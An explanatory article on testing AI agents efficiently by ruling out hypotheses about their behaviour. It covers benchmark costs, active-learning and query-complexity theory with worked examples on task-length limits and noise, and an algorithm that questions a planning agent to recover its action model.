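# Testing AI capabilities by actively ruling out hypotheses

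## Testing an AI agent by ruling out explanations of its behaviour

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment to complete a task, such as repairing a program or carrying a parcel down a corridor. Many current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory, retries and order of steps. Both parts affect what the agent can do, so *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each pairing of a scaffold with a model as a separate agent.

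People who evaluate agents want to know their capabilities, meaning what an agent can achieve over a stated family of tasks and under which conditions. They usually use a benchmark, which gives every agent the same fixed list of tasks and produces a score. Alternatively, an evaluator can list the explanations of the agent's behaviour that seem possible, run a test on which they predict different results, and rule out those that predicted wrongly. The evaluator then uses the remaining explanations to choose the next test, and hopes to learn as much as a benchmark would reveal, or something more useful, from far fewer tests.

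Both approaches usually rely on black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees how the agent responds to inputs but not its internal workings.

### Three descriptions of a delivery robot

Suppose a firm buys a delivery robot for its office building and knows nothing about the robot's software. The staff can think of three descriptions of what it can do. A "full service" robot takes parcels of up to 10 kg to any floor. A "ground floor" robot takes the same parcels but cannot operate the lift. A "light load" robot reaches every floor but cannot pick up anything heavier than 2 kg.

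These three descriptions make up the hypothesis class, the set of descriptions the evaluator will consider. Each test is a query, here a parcel and a destination. The version space is the set of descriptions that agree with every answer so far, so before the first delivery it contains all three.

Sending a 1 kg parcel to the room next door would waste a query, because all three descriptions predict that it will arrive. Real benchmarks contain queries like this. In the original version of τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, a program that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Passing a task that this program also passes does not rule out that the agent did nothing.

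A 5 kg parcel for the third floor is a much better choice, since only the full-service robot can deliver it. If the parcel arrives, one test has eliminated two of the three descriptions. If it does not, the test eliminates only "full service", and the staff need another delivery, say 1 kg to the third floor, to tell the other two apart. They could avoid this second delivery by watching the robot, since a ground-floor robot would carry the heavy parcel as far as the lift, while a light-load robot would leave it in the post room. An evaluator who records where the robot stopped, as well as whether the parcel arrived, eliminates two descriptions with one test whatever the result.

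Choosing the second delivery after seeing the result of the first is adaptive testing, in which earlier results determine which test comes next or when to stop. A non-adaptive evaluator chooses both deliveries beforehand and always makes both. If the staff record only success or failure, and think the three descriptions equally likely, the adaptive procedure needs one and two thirds deliveries on average. The saving is small because there are only three descriptions to tell apart.

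How far well-chosen tests can reduce the number needed depends on the list of descriptions and the tests available. If every test rules out half of the remaining descriptions, twenty answers reduce a million descriptions to one. But if the robot fails at exactly one of a hundred rooms and the staff can try only one room at a time, each successful delivery rules out only that room. The staff may then need 99 deliveries to identify the faulty one, whatever order they try the rooms in. The number of queries needed to reach a stated goal with a stated reliability is called the problem's query complexity, and mathematicians can prove its value for some problems.

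Adaptive testing has its own drawbacks. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 119 papers on more efficient evaluation of language models. They point out that adaptive tests have to run in sequence, and that models given different tests are harder to compare.

A more basic worry is that elimination leads to the true description only if that description is in the hypothesis class, an assumption known as realizability. Suppose the robot carries up to 7 kg to any floor, but nobody thought to list that possibility. When the 5 kg parcel arrives, "full service" is the only description left, so the staff wrongly conclude that the robot will also take an 8 kg parcel. Nothing they have observed contradicts this conclusion. This is a case of misspecification, in which realizability fails or the statistical model used to choose the tests is wrong. Misspecification can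 sometimes be detected because the answers eliminate every description on the list, but here one description remains.

The example also assumes that the robot behaves the same way every time, but agents built on language models often do not. If a robot drops one parcel in ten at random, a single failure can rule out a description that is right nine times in ten, so the evaluator has to repeat tests or weigh the descriptions by probability instead of deleting them. The variation can be large. Hugging Face cites a τ-bench result in which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when evaluators required consistent success over eight runs.

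Most attempts to choose tests well draw on two older traditions, experimental design and active learning. Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with planning measurements so that each one reduces uncertainty as much as possible. Active learning applies a similar idea in machine learning. An algorithm selects the examples for people to label, often those on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, instead of sampling at random.

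Psychometrics is the measurement of human abilities through tests. One of its methods, item response theory, uses earlier test-takers' answers to estimate how difficult and how informative each question is. Adaptive exams then use these estimates to choose questions that suit each person. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, recommend psychometrics to AI evaluators for its explicit theories of capability. But they warn that its models treat mistakes as random noise, whereas AI systems also make systematic ones, for instance when the wording of a question changes.

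### Five goals of efficient testing

"Efficient testing" can refer to at least five goals, and a saving on one of them may be worth nothing for another.

Identification is the most ambitious goal. The evaluator wants a full description of the agent, good enough to predict what it will do on any query in the family. The owners of the delivery robot wanted this.

An evaluator who is estimating a benchmark score needs only one number, the share of tasks on a given list that the agent would pass if it attempted them all. A robot that fails only in the basement can have the same score as one that fails only on the top floor, and the evaluator has no reason to find out where each robot fails.

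Ranking two agents requires knowing only which one does better, not their scores. A few tasks may be enough when one agent is far ahead, but Ling and colleagues note that comparing two close models can require almost the full benchmark.

A tester looking for failures wants to quickly find cases where the agent goes wrong. In the building with a hundred rooms, this tester is done once they find the bad room.

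Certification means establishing that a capability holds for every task in the family, including those nobody has run. One failure refutes that claim. Unless the family is small enough to test completely, passes support the claim only under an assumption that connects the untested tasks to the tested ones.

These goals call for different tests. An evaluator who only wants to rank known agents can drop the tasks that all of them pass, but certification has to keep those tasks because a new agent might fail one. If a tester picks tasks because the agent will probably fail them, the failure rate does not show how the agent would perform in ordinary use. Adaptive selection creates a milder version of this problem. Ling and colleagues caution that the selected tasks may no longer represent the full benchmark, in which case the score needs a statistical correction. They also describe methods that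 return only a winner or a pass/fail decision, which are unsuitable when an evaluator needs a score.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives direct evidence of such a conflict for agents. Small sets of tasks ranked agents almost correctly even where they predicted the agents' scores badly.

A claim that a method needs ten times fewer tests therefore means little without a stated goal and a baseline. Any small sample uses fewer tests than the full benchmark, so the harder comparison is with a random sample of the same size. According to Ling and colleagues, random sampling can be competitive with more complex selection methods.

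### What it costs to run an agent

A redundant test takes more computation with an agent than with a chatbot that answers exam questions, because the agent has to complete a whole run of many steps instead of giving one more answer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks carried out through a computer terminal, with a limit of three hours per task. The agents called their underlying model about 260 times per task on average.

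The standard reference for costs is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of about $40,000, or a little under two dollars per run. Ndzomga points out that HAL used at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of scaffold and model only once. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

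Costs vary widely around the average. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on resolving real software issues, and HAL uses a 50-task version. In Ndzomga's breakdown, the median run of that version cost $163, but the cost of a single task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1, a factor of 400. Cost depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Hugging Face describes a separate comparison of agent configurations in which costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33.

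The table lists these figures beside newer ones from 2026. For the two longer SWE-bench suites, each per-task figure is the cost of a pass divided by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Costs from | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | Ndzomga | 50 | median $163, highest $1,600 | $0.08–$32 |
| SWE-bench Verified, full | Shi and colleagues | 500 | $715–$935 | $1.43–$1.87 |
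| SWE-bench Multimodal | Shi and colleagues | 517 | $641–$2,270 | $1.24–$4.39 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Li and colleagues | 77 | $285–$30,581 | $3.71–$397 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the three frontier models that Shi and colleagues list cost less per task than HAL's median of $3.26. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but it gives no sign that tests of the same kind are getting more expensive. Testing costs the most when the most expensive models run longer tasks. Running GPT-6 Astra once on the 77 terminal tasks costs about three quarters of HAL's total spending. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers long tasks in AI research and development, reports averages between $3.9 and $89.9 per task, depending on the model.

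A real bill would probably be much lower than $30,581. Li and colleagues used list prices with no discount for cached text, although an agent resends its growing history to the model at every step. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a price and performance page from an independent testing firm, lists $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a 90% discount for cached ones. Nearly all of the $397 per task is for input at the full rate. If most of that input were cached, the task would cost closer to $50. Prices have also fallen since. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, with cached input down from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens.

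Even at a discount, testing gets expensive because developers run benchmarks dozens of times in a development cycle, as Shi and colleagues describe, while adjusting the prompts, scaffold and model. They put one full run of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5 at $760, so 24 runs would cost about $18,000.

The number of tests is only a rough guide to cost, however, because failures cost more than successes. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra used $664 on an average unsolved task and $101 on a solved one. An evaluator who looks for the limit of an agent's ability will choose many tasks that it fails, and so may halve the number of tests without halving the cost. Evaluators can also save within each run. Shi and colleagues stop a run once its outcome becomes predictable, which cut the agents' steps by between 13% and 26% on three benchmarks.

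Fixed suites have the advantage in time because their tasks can all run at once, while an adaptive evaluator has to wait for one answer before choosing the next test. Kapoor and Stroebl cut evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading tasks over hundreds of virtual machines. In the terminal benchmark, the models alone took about 94 minutes per task on average, so all 77 tasks would take five days in sequence, compared with three hours in parallel. An adaptive test that needed only ten tasks of average length and price would cost about an eighth as much as the full suite but still take nearly sixteen hours.

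## Finding the limit of an agent's ability: how many tests theory requires

Suppose an evaluator has tasks of every length from 1 to 16 steps and wants to find the longest one an agent can complete. Assume for now that the agent completes every task up to some limit, fails every longer one, and behaves the same way each time. The limit can be any whole number from 0 to 16, so there are 17 hypotheses.

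The evaluator starts near the middle, at length 8. A pass leaves the nine limits from 8 to 16, and a failure leaves the eight from 0 to 7. If the true limit is 11, the agent passes at 8, fails at 12, passes at 10 and passes at 11. The set of limits still possible, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named the version space in the 1970s, shrinks from 17 to 9, 4, 2 and then 1. This procedure, called halving, never takes more than five tests. It takes four tests for 15 of the limits and five for the other two, an average of 4.1 if all limits are equally likely.

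An evaluator who chooses the tests in advance must include all 16 lengths. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives the general condition that a fixed set of queries must include, for every pair of hypotheses, at least one query on which the two differ. Limits of 11 and 12 differ only at length 12, so an evaluator who leaves that length out cannot tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to every other length.

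The gap is smaller if the evaluator accepts a rough answer. Five fixed tests, at lengths 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, narrow the limit to at most three neighbouring values, and an adaptive evaluator gets the same precision from three tests. Evaluators who cannot wait for five runs in sequence can compromise by running lengths 4, 8 and 12 together, then every length still in doubt, which takes two rounds and at most seven tests.

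### The saving comes from structure

All of this assumes that the agent has a single cut-off. If any pattern of passes and failures is possible, there are 2^16, or 65,536, hypotheses, and the evaluator can't infer the result at one length from the results at the other fifteen. The evaluator then needs 16 tests, whether they are chosen adaptively or fixed in advance.

A small class of hypotheses can require as many tests as a large one, as with the delivery robot that fails in one unknown room. If the agent passes at every length except possibly one, there are again 17 hypotheses, one for each possible fault and one for no fault. Confirming that there is no fault takes all 16 tests.

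| What the evaluator assumes | Hypotheses | Fixed test | Adaptive test, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success up to a limit | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| Failure at one length at most | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Any pattern of success | 65,536 | 16 | 16 |

The number of hypotheses sets a minimum number of queries. For any query, one of the two possible answers rules out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, so with N hypotheses the worst case takes at least log₂ N queries. For N = 17 this is 4.09, so five queries are needed. Bshouty notes that randomising the choice of queries hardly helps, since an evaluator who accepts a one-in-four chance of error still needs at least log₂ N − 1 queries. The bound assumes yes/no answers. If the evaluator also records the step at which the agent breaks down, and if the agent always breaks down at the first step past its limit, one run at length 16 is enough to identify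 the limit.

Whether log₂ N queries are also enough depends on what the evaluator may ask. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes a halving strategy that always works, and traces it to Barzdin and Freivald in 1972. The learner proposes a complete description based on the majority vote of the remaining hypotheses, and an informant either confirms it or supplies a counterexample. Each counterexample contradicts the majority and so removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses. No such informant exists for an AI agent, although Angluin shows that random tests can stand in for one if the learner tolerates a small error. An evaluator's queries to an agent are membership queries, each of which tests whether the agent can do a particular task. Angluin proves that some classes of N hypotheses require N − 1 membership queries, as the single-fault class does.

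Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, capture the difference between easy and hard classes in one quantity, the star number. It is the size of the largest set of queries in which every query has an exception to the same starting hypothesis. An exception is another hypothesis in the class that differs from the starting one on that query and on no other query in the set. With a single cut-off the star number is 2, since a limit of 11 has only the neighbours 10 and 12. In the single-fault class it is 16. An evaluator can apply this test to a real hypothesis class by counting its descriptions of the form "the same, except for this one task".

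Many such exceptions arise if the tasks in the example vary in the number of tools they require as well as in length. Suppose that when tasks are plotted by these two quantities, a straight line separates those the agent can do from those it can't. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) shows that if the tasks lie on a circle, some hypotheses cannot be identified without running every task, because a line can separate any single task from the rest. But if all the ways a line can divide m such tasks are equally likely, the expected number of runs grows only with log m.

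The average number of queries can still be large. Dasgupta also considers an agent that succeeds at exactly d of m tasks, where d is at least 2 and every combination is equally likely, and proves that for some such classes every strategy needs at least m/8 queries on average.

Richer queries can make the number needed logarithmic again. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) let the learner also ask which of two points lies closer to the boundary. The learner then needs only about log m queries in the plane, though in three dimensions the worst case is again proportional to m. Partial progress on failed tasks might provide such comparisons for an agent, if it reliably reflects how far each task was beyond the agent's ability.

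An evaluator could also reduce the number of runs by combining tasks. Bshouty's survey opens with Robert Dorfman's 1943 proposal to pool soldiers' blood samples, so that one negative result cleared a whole group. An evaluator looking for a single fault could similarly chain eight tasks into one run and halve the chain whenever it fails, which finds the fault in at most five runs instead of 16. But a pooled blood test costs about as much as a single one, whereas an agent has to carry out every task in the chain. Five runs with chains of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 tasks add up to 16 tasks, so chaining reduces the number of runs but not the amount of work.

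Halving has another weakness when the assumption of a single cut-off is false. Each test leaves at least one hypothesis whether the agent passes or fails, so the search always ends with exactly one limit. Suppose an agent passes at every length up to 11 except 5, perhaps because that task needs an unfamiliar tool. The evaluator tests lengths 8, 12, 10 and 11, sees a failure only at 12, and reports a limit of 11. To notice the failure at 5, they would have to run tests for which all the remaining hypotheses predict the same result. Ruling out every such exception would mean testing all twelve remaining lengths, so halving would no longer reduce the number of tests.

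### Splitting the remaining hypotheses greedily

With a single cut-off, there is always a test that splits the version space nearly in half. Other classes may offer only uneven splits, which makes it harder to choose the order of the tests. A computer could in principle search every possible plan, but Hyafil and Rivest proved that finding the best one is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the class grows. Most practical methods are greedy. They choose the test that divides the remaining probability most evenly, see the answer, and choose again.

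Dasgupta gave the first general proof of a bound on the average number of queries the greedy rule needs. If the least likely hypothesis has probability p, the rule needs on average at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many queries as the best possible plan, which is 4 ln N times as many for N equally likely hypotheses. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) cites a tighter factor of ln(1/p) + 1. Both results assume that the answers contain no errors and that the true hypothesis is among those being considered.

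These guarantees are weak for small classes. With 17 possible limits, the best plan takes 4.1 tests on average. Dasgupta's bound guarantees only that the greedy rule averages at most 47 tests, when just 16 different tests exist, and the tighter bound lowers this to 15.8. The greedy rule is actually optimal here. The theorems matter more for large classes, where they show that the greedy rule won't need millions of queries if the best plan needs a few dozen.

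Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain why shortsightedness does so little harm. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a query can only fall as more answers come in. In the 16-length example, a first test at length 8 eliminates 8.5 of the 17 hypotheses on average. If the agent has already failed at 12, only 12 hypotheses remain and the same test eliminates 5.3 on average. Because no query becomes more useful later, an evaluator who always takes the best one now loses little. Golovin and Krause's bound for the greedy rule is weaker than Dasgupta's because it squares the logarithm, but their argument extends more easily to queries that use different amounts of resources or have more than two outcomes.

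The greedy rule can still need far more queries than the best plan. Dasgupta constructs a class of 2n + 1 hypotheses with very unequal probabilities for which the best plan takes fewer than three queries on average, while the greedy one takes at least n/2. He also describes classes made up of dense clusters, where the evaluator should first find the right cluster even if another query would immediately eliminate more hypotheses.

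Choosing the next test is harder when some tests use more resources than others. The usual adjustment is to divide each test's expected benefit by the resources it uses. Suppose a task of length k uses k units, so that running all 16 uses 136. The adjusted rule starts at length 1, where a test eliminates 1.9 hypotheses on average for one unit, rather than at length 8, where it eliminates 8.5 for eight units. The adjusted rule uses 35.6 units on average to find the limit, slightly more than the 34.9 used by plain halving, which ignores resource use. Both totals are about a quarter of what the full set uses.

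### Asking only where hypotheses disagree

An evaluator can find the most even split only by knowing what every remaining hypothesis predicts for every query, which is impossible when there are billions of hypotheses. Disagreement-based methods need less of this information.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee in 1992. Dasgupta's 2017 talk *Towards a theory of interactive learning* describes a version with a committee of two. The learner receives a random query and draws two of the remaining hypotheses at random, in proportion to their probability. If the two predict different answers, the learner asks the query and deletes the hypotheses that predicted wrongly. Otherwise it moves on to another query.

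In the 16-length example, two random limits disagree about a task of length 8 half the time, but about a task of length 1 or 16 only 11% of the time. The committee method therefore tests the middle lengths far more often, without needing to calculate the midpoint. If hypotheses with total probability q predict a pass, two independent draws disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This is also the expected share of the remaining probability that the query eliminates, so the committee method favours the same queries as the greedy rule.

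The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule, from 1994, is simpler still. The learner goes through queries in random order and asks only those on which at least two remaining hypotheses disagree. After a pass at 8 and a failure at 12, these queries, called the region of disagreement, are lengths 9, 10 and 11. The rule doesn't look for an even split, so with an unlucky order it could test all 16 lengths. But when all limits are equally likely, it needs 4.9 tests on average, compared with 4.1 for halving. Most of the saving comes from skipping tests whose result is already certain, and choosing the best of the remaining tests adds rather little.

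How well the rule does on other classes depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this, the disagreement coefficient, in 2007. For each r, one takes all hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a share r of the queries, finds the share of queries on which at least two of them disagree, and divides that share by r. The coefficient, written θ, is the largest value of this ratio over the relevant range of r.

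With a single cut-off, the limits within j steps of the true one disagree about at most 2j lengths, so θ is 2. In the single-fault class, if the agent has no faults, each alternative differs from the truth at only one of the 16 lengths, but together the alternatives disagree about all 16. Dividing the share of lengths in dispute, 1, by the share each alternative gets wrong, 1/16, gives a θ of 16. When θ is large, hypotheses can each be almost right and together still disagree about nearly every query.

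*Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) shows that, without noise, the region of disagreement halves after roughly every θ × d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of queries on which the class allows every combination of answers, which is 1 for a single cut-off. Reaching an error rate of ε therefore takes on the order of θ × d × log(1/ε) queries, whereas random sampling takes about d/ε. The advantage over random sampling disappears once θ is as large as 1/ε. Hanneke and Yang prove that the star number is the value of θ under the least favourable distribution of queries.

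### Expected information gain

Bayesian experimental design also leads to similar conclusions. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the information it is expected to yield. The evaluator assigns a probability P to each hypothesis and measures the uncertainty as entropy, the sum of −P log₂ P over all hypotheses. For 17 equally likely limits, the entropy is 4.09 bits. The expected information gain of a query is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

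The same quantity also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator knew which hypothesis was true, and this form is often easier to use. When every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, the second term is zero. If hypotheses with total probability q predict a pass, the gain is then −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is largest, at one bit, when q = ½. The best test therefore splits the probability evenly, and Golovin and colleagues note that greedy information gain and greedy splitting are equivalent in this setting. A first test at length 8 gains 0.998 bits, while one at length 16 gains only 0.32. The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule would accept either.

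The best test splits the probability as evenly as possible, rather than the number of hypotheses. Suppose the agent's predecessor had a limit of 11, and the evaluator gives that value a probability of one half and divides the rest equally among the other sixteen. The best first test is then at length 11, which gives an expected 0.93 bits of information, compared with 0.81 at length 8.

When hypotheses predict random answers, committee members can disagree on a query that provides no information. Suppose a task ends in a coin toss, so every hypothesis gives the agent a 50% chance of success. If two committee members each simulate a run, their results differ half the time, as often as on the best possible query. But the agent's actual result cannot favour any hypothesis over another, so the expected information gain is zero.

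A less extreme case is more likely in practice. On one task, half of the hypotheses predict a 90% chance of success and the other half predict 10%. On another, the predictions are 60% and 40%. Both tasks divide the hypotheses evenly, and the evaluator is equally unsure of each result, but the first task gives 0.53 bits of information about the hypotheses and the second gives 0.03. An evaluator who selects tasks because their outcomes are unpredictable will end up with many like the second.

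Information about the hypotheses may also be the wrong thing to maximise. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent can handle length 12 should test length 12 and stop, although a search for the exact limit would begin at 8. Golovin and colleagues give an example with n hypotheses in which one query answers the question that matters, while the greedy splitting rule may need n/2 queries on average. Maximising information about the question itself solves this case but can fail when two results answer the question together and neither is informative alone, for instance when all that matters is whether they match. A rule that looks only one query ahead then assigns no value to either query. In the worst example that Golovin and colleagues construct, such a rule needs on the order of n/log n times as many queries as the optimum.

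### When one answer in ten is wrong

Now suppose that 10% of test results are wrong at random, as when the unreliable robot drops a parcel. A failure at length 8 no longer proves that the limit is below 8, because an agent with a limit of 8 or more would also fail there 10% of the time. Halving with one run per length still rules out hypotheses after a single result, so it reports the wrong limit about 35% of the time.

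After each answer, the evaluator uses Bayes' rule to reweight the hypotheses instead of eliminating any. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, 0.9 or 0.1, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Starting from 17 equally likely limits, a failure at length 8 lowers the combined probability of the limits from 8 to 16 from 53% to 11%. A second failure at the same length lowers it to 1.4%. No hypothesis's probability ever reaches zero, so the version space never shrinks if it contains every hypothesis with a positive probability, as Golovin and colleagues define it. The evaluator stops when the probability of one hypothesis passes a chosen level, say 95%.

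The information measure gives a benchmark for how many queries this should take. An answer with a 10% error rate contains 0.47 bits of noise, which leaves at most 0.53 bits about the agent. Identifying one of 17 equally likely limits requires 4.09 bits, so it should take about eight queries (4.09 / 0.53 ≈ 7.7).

Eight tests is an optimistic estimate, because a test yields the full 0.53 bits only if it splits the probability evenly, and towards the end no test does. For example, once the evaluator is 90% sure that the limit is 11 and gives the remaining 10% to 12, another test at length 12 yields only 0.21 bits, so confirming an answer that is probably right takes extra tests.

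A simple remedy is to keep halving but repeat each task until the same result has occurred two or three times. The table compares this with running all 16 lengths once and choosing the limit that best fits the results. The figures are calculated for this example, assuming all limits are equally likely.

| Procedure | Average number of runs | Chance of a wrong limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halving, one run per length | 4.1 | 35% |
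| Halving, until a result occurs twice | 9.0 | 11% |
| Halving, until a result occurs three times | 13.7 | 3.5% |
| All 16 lengths once | 16 | about 26% |

Adaptive testing still has a clear advantage here because it concentrates the repetitions near the limit, while most of the fixed test's runs are far from it. However, the fixed test is usually off by only a length or two, whereas a mistake at the first step of halving may give an estimate of 7 for an agent whose limit is 16.

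Assuming a uniform error rate of 10% also makes the evaluator's job look too easy. A real agent's success rate is more likely to decline gradually as tasks get longer, so results near the limit resemble coin tosses. At an error rate of 40%, one answer provides at most 0.03 bits. Item response theory replaces the sharp cut-off with a curve for this reason, and measures the value of a task by its Fisher information.

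Repeating a test helps only if the errors are independent. Golovin and Krause distinguish this case from persistent noise, where repeating a query always produces the same answer. A language model that samples its words afresh on each run may fail once and then succeed, but a faulty grading script that rejects a correct solution will reject it every time. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that under persistent noise, the chance of error may stay above zero even after the learner has used every test.

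Golovin and colleagues deal with persistent noise by adding hypotheses. If exactly one of the 16 results is wrong and nobody knows which, they replace each hypothesis with 16 noisy copies, one for each possible error, making 272 in the example. Each copy predicts definite answers, so the evaluator can again eliminate copies, and only has to find out which original the surviving ones belong to. Their rule, EC², links every two copies of different originals and chooses the query expected to cut the most links, weighted by probability. A query cuts a link when it eliminates at least one of the two copies. The average number of queries stays within a factor of 2 ln(1/p) + 1 of the best plan's, where p is now the probability of the least likely copy.

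Golovin and colleagues note that running every test is certain to reveal the true hypothesis if every pair of the original hypotheses differs on at least three queries. In the 16-length example, limits of 11 and 13 differ on only two, lengths 12 and 13. If the agent passes everything up to 11, fails at 12, passes at 13 and fails after that, the limit could be 11 with a wrong result at 13, or 13 with a wrong result at 12. Using three different tasks of every length would remove the ambiguity.

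Errors may also arise because no hypothesis in the class fits the agent. In what theorists call the agnostic setting, the best hypothesis in the class gives the wrong answer to some share η of queries, for whatever reason, and the learner tries to get within ε of that error rate. The first general-purpose algorithm with proven gains in this setting was A² ("agnostic active"), from 2006. It discards a hypothesis only once the evidence reliably shows that another makes fewer errors.

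According to *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011), the number of queries needed depends heavily on the type of error. If the true cut-off is in the class and each answer is wrong with a probability safely below one half, as in the 10% example, the number rises only by constant and logarithmic factors. In the agnostic setting, the worst case requires on the order of d × η²/ε² queries. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) gives an upper bound with a matching pattern. Its main term grows in proportion to the number of candidate queries, shrinks as θ or the best hypothesis's error rate falls, and vanishes when that error rate is zero.

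An evaluator using a much finer scale of lengths, with d = 1 and θ = 2, might want to come within one percentage point of the best achievable error. Leaving out constants, the noiseless formula θ × d × log₂(1/ε) gives about 13 queries. If the best single cut-off misclassifies 10% of tasks, the agnostic formula gives 100, compared with about 1,000 for random sampling. Adaptive testing still needs only a tenth as many queries, but the number now grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), so halving the tolerated error quadruples it.

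## Questioning a planning agent: the Agent Interrogation Algorithm

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) applies hypothesis elimination to an agent that plans and acts. Its Agent Interrogation Algorithm gives the agent short plans to run in a simulator and uses the results to establish what each of the agent's actions requires and does. This is the most literal case of hypothesis elimination applied to an AI agent. The hypothesis class contains every description that a certain formal language can express, so the number of hypotheses is astronomical, compared with 17 in the search for a cut-off on a scale of task lengths.

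### Planning models as hypotheses

A planning model describes each action by its precondition, the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and its effect, the facts it changes. For example, an agent can load a package into a truck only if both are at the same location. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer at that location. Planning researchers call this format STRIPS, after a planning program from 1971.

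An action's precondition may require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or place no condition on it. The action's effect may make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. This gives nine combinations for each pair of an action and a fact, but the format excludes two as redundant, leaving seven. An action that requires a fact to be true cannot also make it true, and an action that requires a fact to be false cannot also make it false. Two actions and five facts make ten pairs, which gives 7^10, or about 282 million, possible models. With six actions and 18 facts there are up to 7^108, a number with 92 digits.

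A single observation can rule out many of these models. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) treats planning models as a version space and derives how each observation shrinks it. Successes are much more informative than failures. If an agent performs an action successfully, that action cannot require any fact that was false at the time to be true, or any fact that was true to be false. A failure shows only that the agent lacked at least one requirement, not which one.

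For an action with 18 relevant facts, the precondition could take 3^18, or about 387 million, forms. One success narrows these to 2^18, or 262,144, while a failure would rule out only those 262,144. An evaluator who wants to learn about an action should therefore first find a situation in which it works.

### Loading a truck

The algorithm works with abstract models rather than listing complete ones. An abstract model leaves most details unspecified, so it represents every complete model consistent with it. Verma and colleagues give the example of an agent with one action, loading a truck, and three relevant facts: whether the truck is at the location, whether the package is there, and whether the package is in the truck. There are 7^3, or 343, possible complete models of this agent.

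Suppose the algorithm first tests whether the package must be at the location before loading. It creates three abstract models: one in which the package must be there, one in which it must not be there, and one in which it may be anywhere. It then takes two of them, say "must be there" and "must not be there", and looks for a query for which they predict different results. One such query starts with the truck and the package both at the depot and tells the agent to load. The agent runs this one-step plan in the simulator and returns the number of steps it completed and the final state. The loading succeeds, so the algorithm discards "must not be there", which eliminates 98 of the 343 complete models.

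To separate "must be there" from "may be anywhere", the algorithm needs a starting state with the truck at the depot and the package somewhere else. This time the agent fails. The algorithm doesn't discard anything yet, because a failure like this can also come from another requirement that it has not considered. It first looks for a situation where the same facts hold, along with some additional ones, and the action works. It then checks the additional facts one at a time. Here only the package's presence at the depot matters, so the algorithm also discards "may be anywhere", which rules out 147 more models.

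The next question is whether loading changes the fact that the package is at the depot. The first run already showed that it does, because in the final state the package was in the truck and no longer at the depot. The implementation stores every answer, so it can reuse this one without another run. This leaves 49 models, one for each way of settling the other two facts.

The right query was easy to find in this example, but it would be harder to find with dozens of facts. Sometimes the agent must also act before it reaches a state where two models disagree. For example, if the truck starts empty, the agent must load it before the evaluator can test unloading. Verma and colleagues therefore turn the search for a query into a planning problem and solve it with standard planning software.

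The planning problem contains two copies of every fact, one for each model. An action is available if at least one model allows it. If both do, the action changes each copy as the corresponding model predicts. If only one does, a marker becomes true. The goal is to make the marker true or to make the two copies of some fact differ, so any plan that reaches the goal is a query for which the models predict different outcomes. Verma and colleagues prove that, from a given starting state, such a plan exists exactly when a distinguishing query does.

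This is less demanding than the greedy rule, since any query that separates the two models is enough. Verma and colleagues consider it infeasible to calculate information gain in the usual way here, because the evaluator would have to do so for all possible plans.

### How many queries the algorithm needed

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on agents that ran hidden models from ten domains of the International Planning Competition. It recovered the correct model in every domain. The table shows six of the ten, with query counts averaged over ten runs on different problems.

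| Domain | Facts | Actions | Possible models, at most | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 7^15 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 7^36 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 7^108 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 7^738 | 370 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 7^1,411 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 7^1,000 | 535 |

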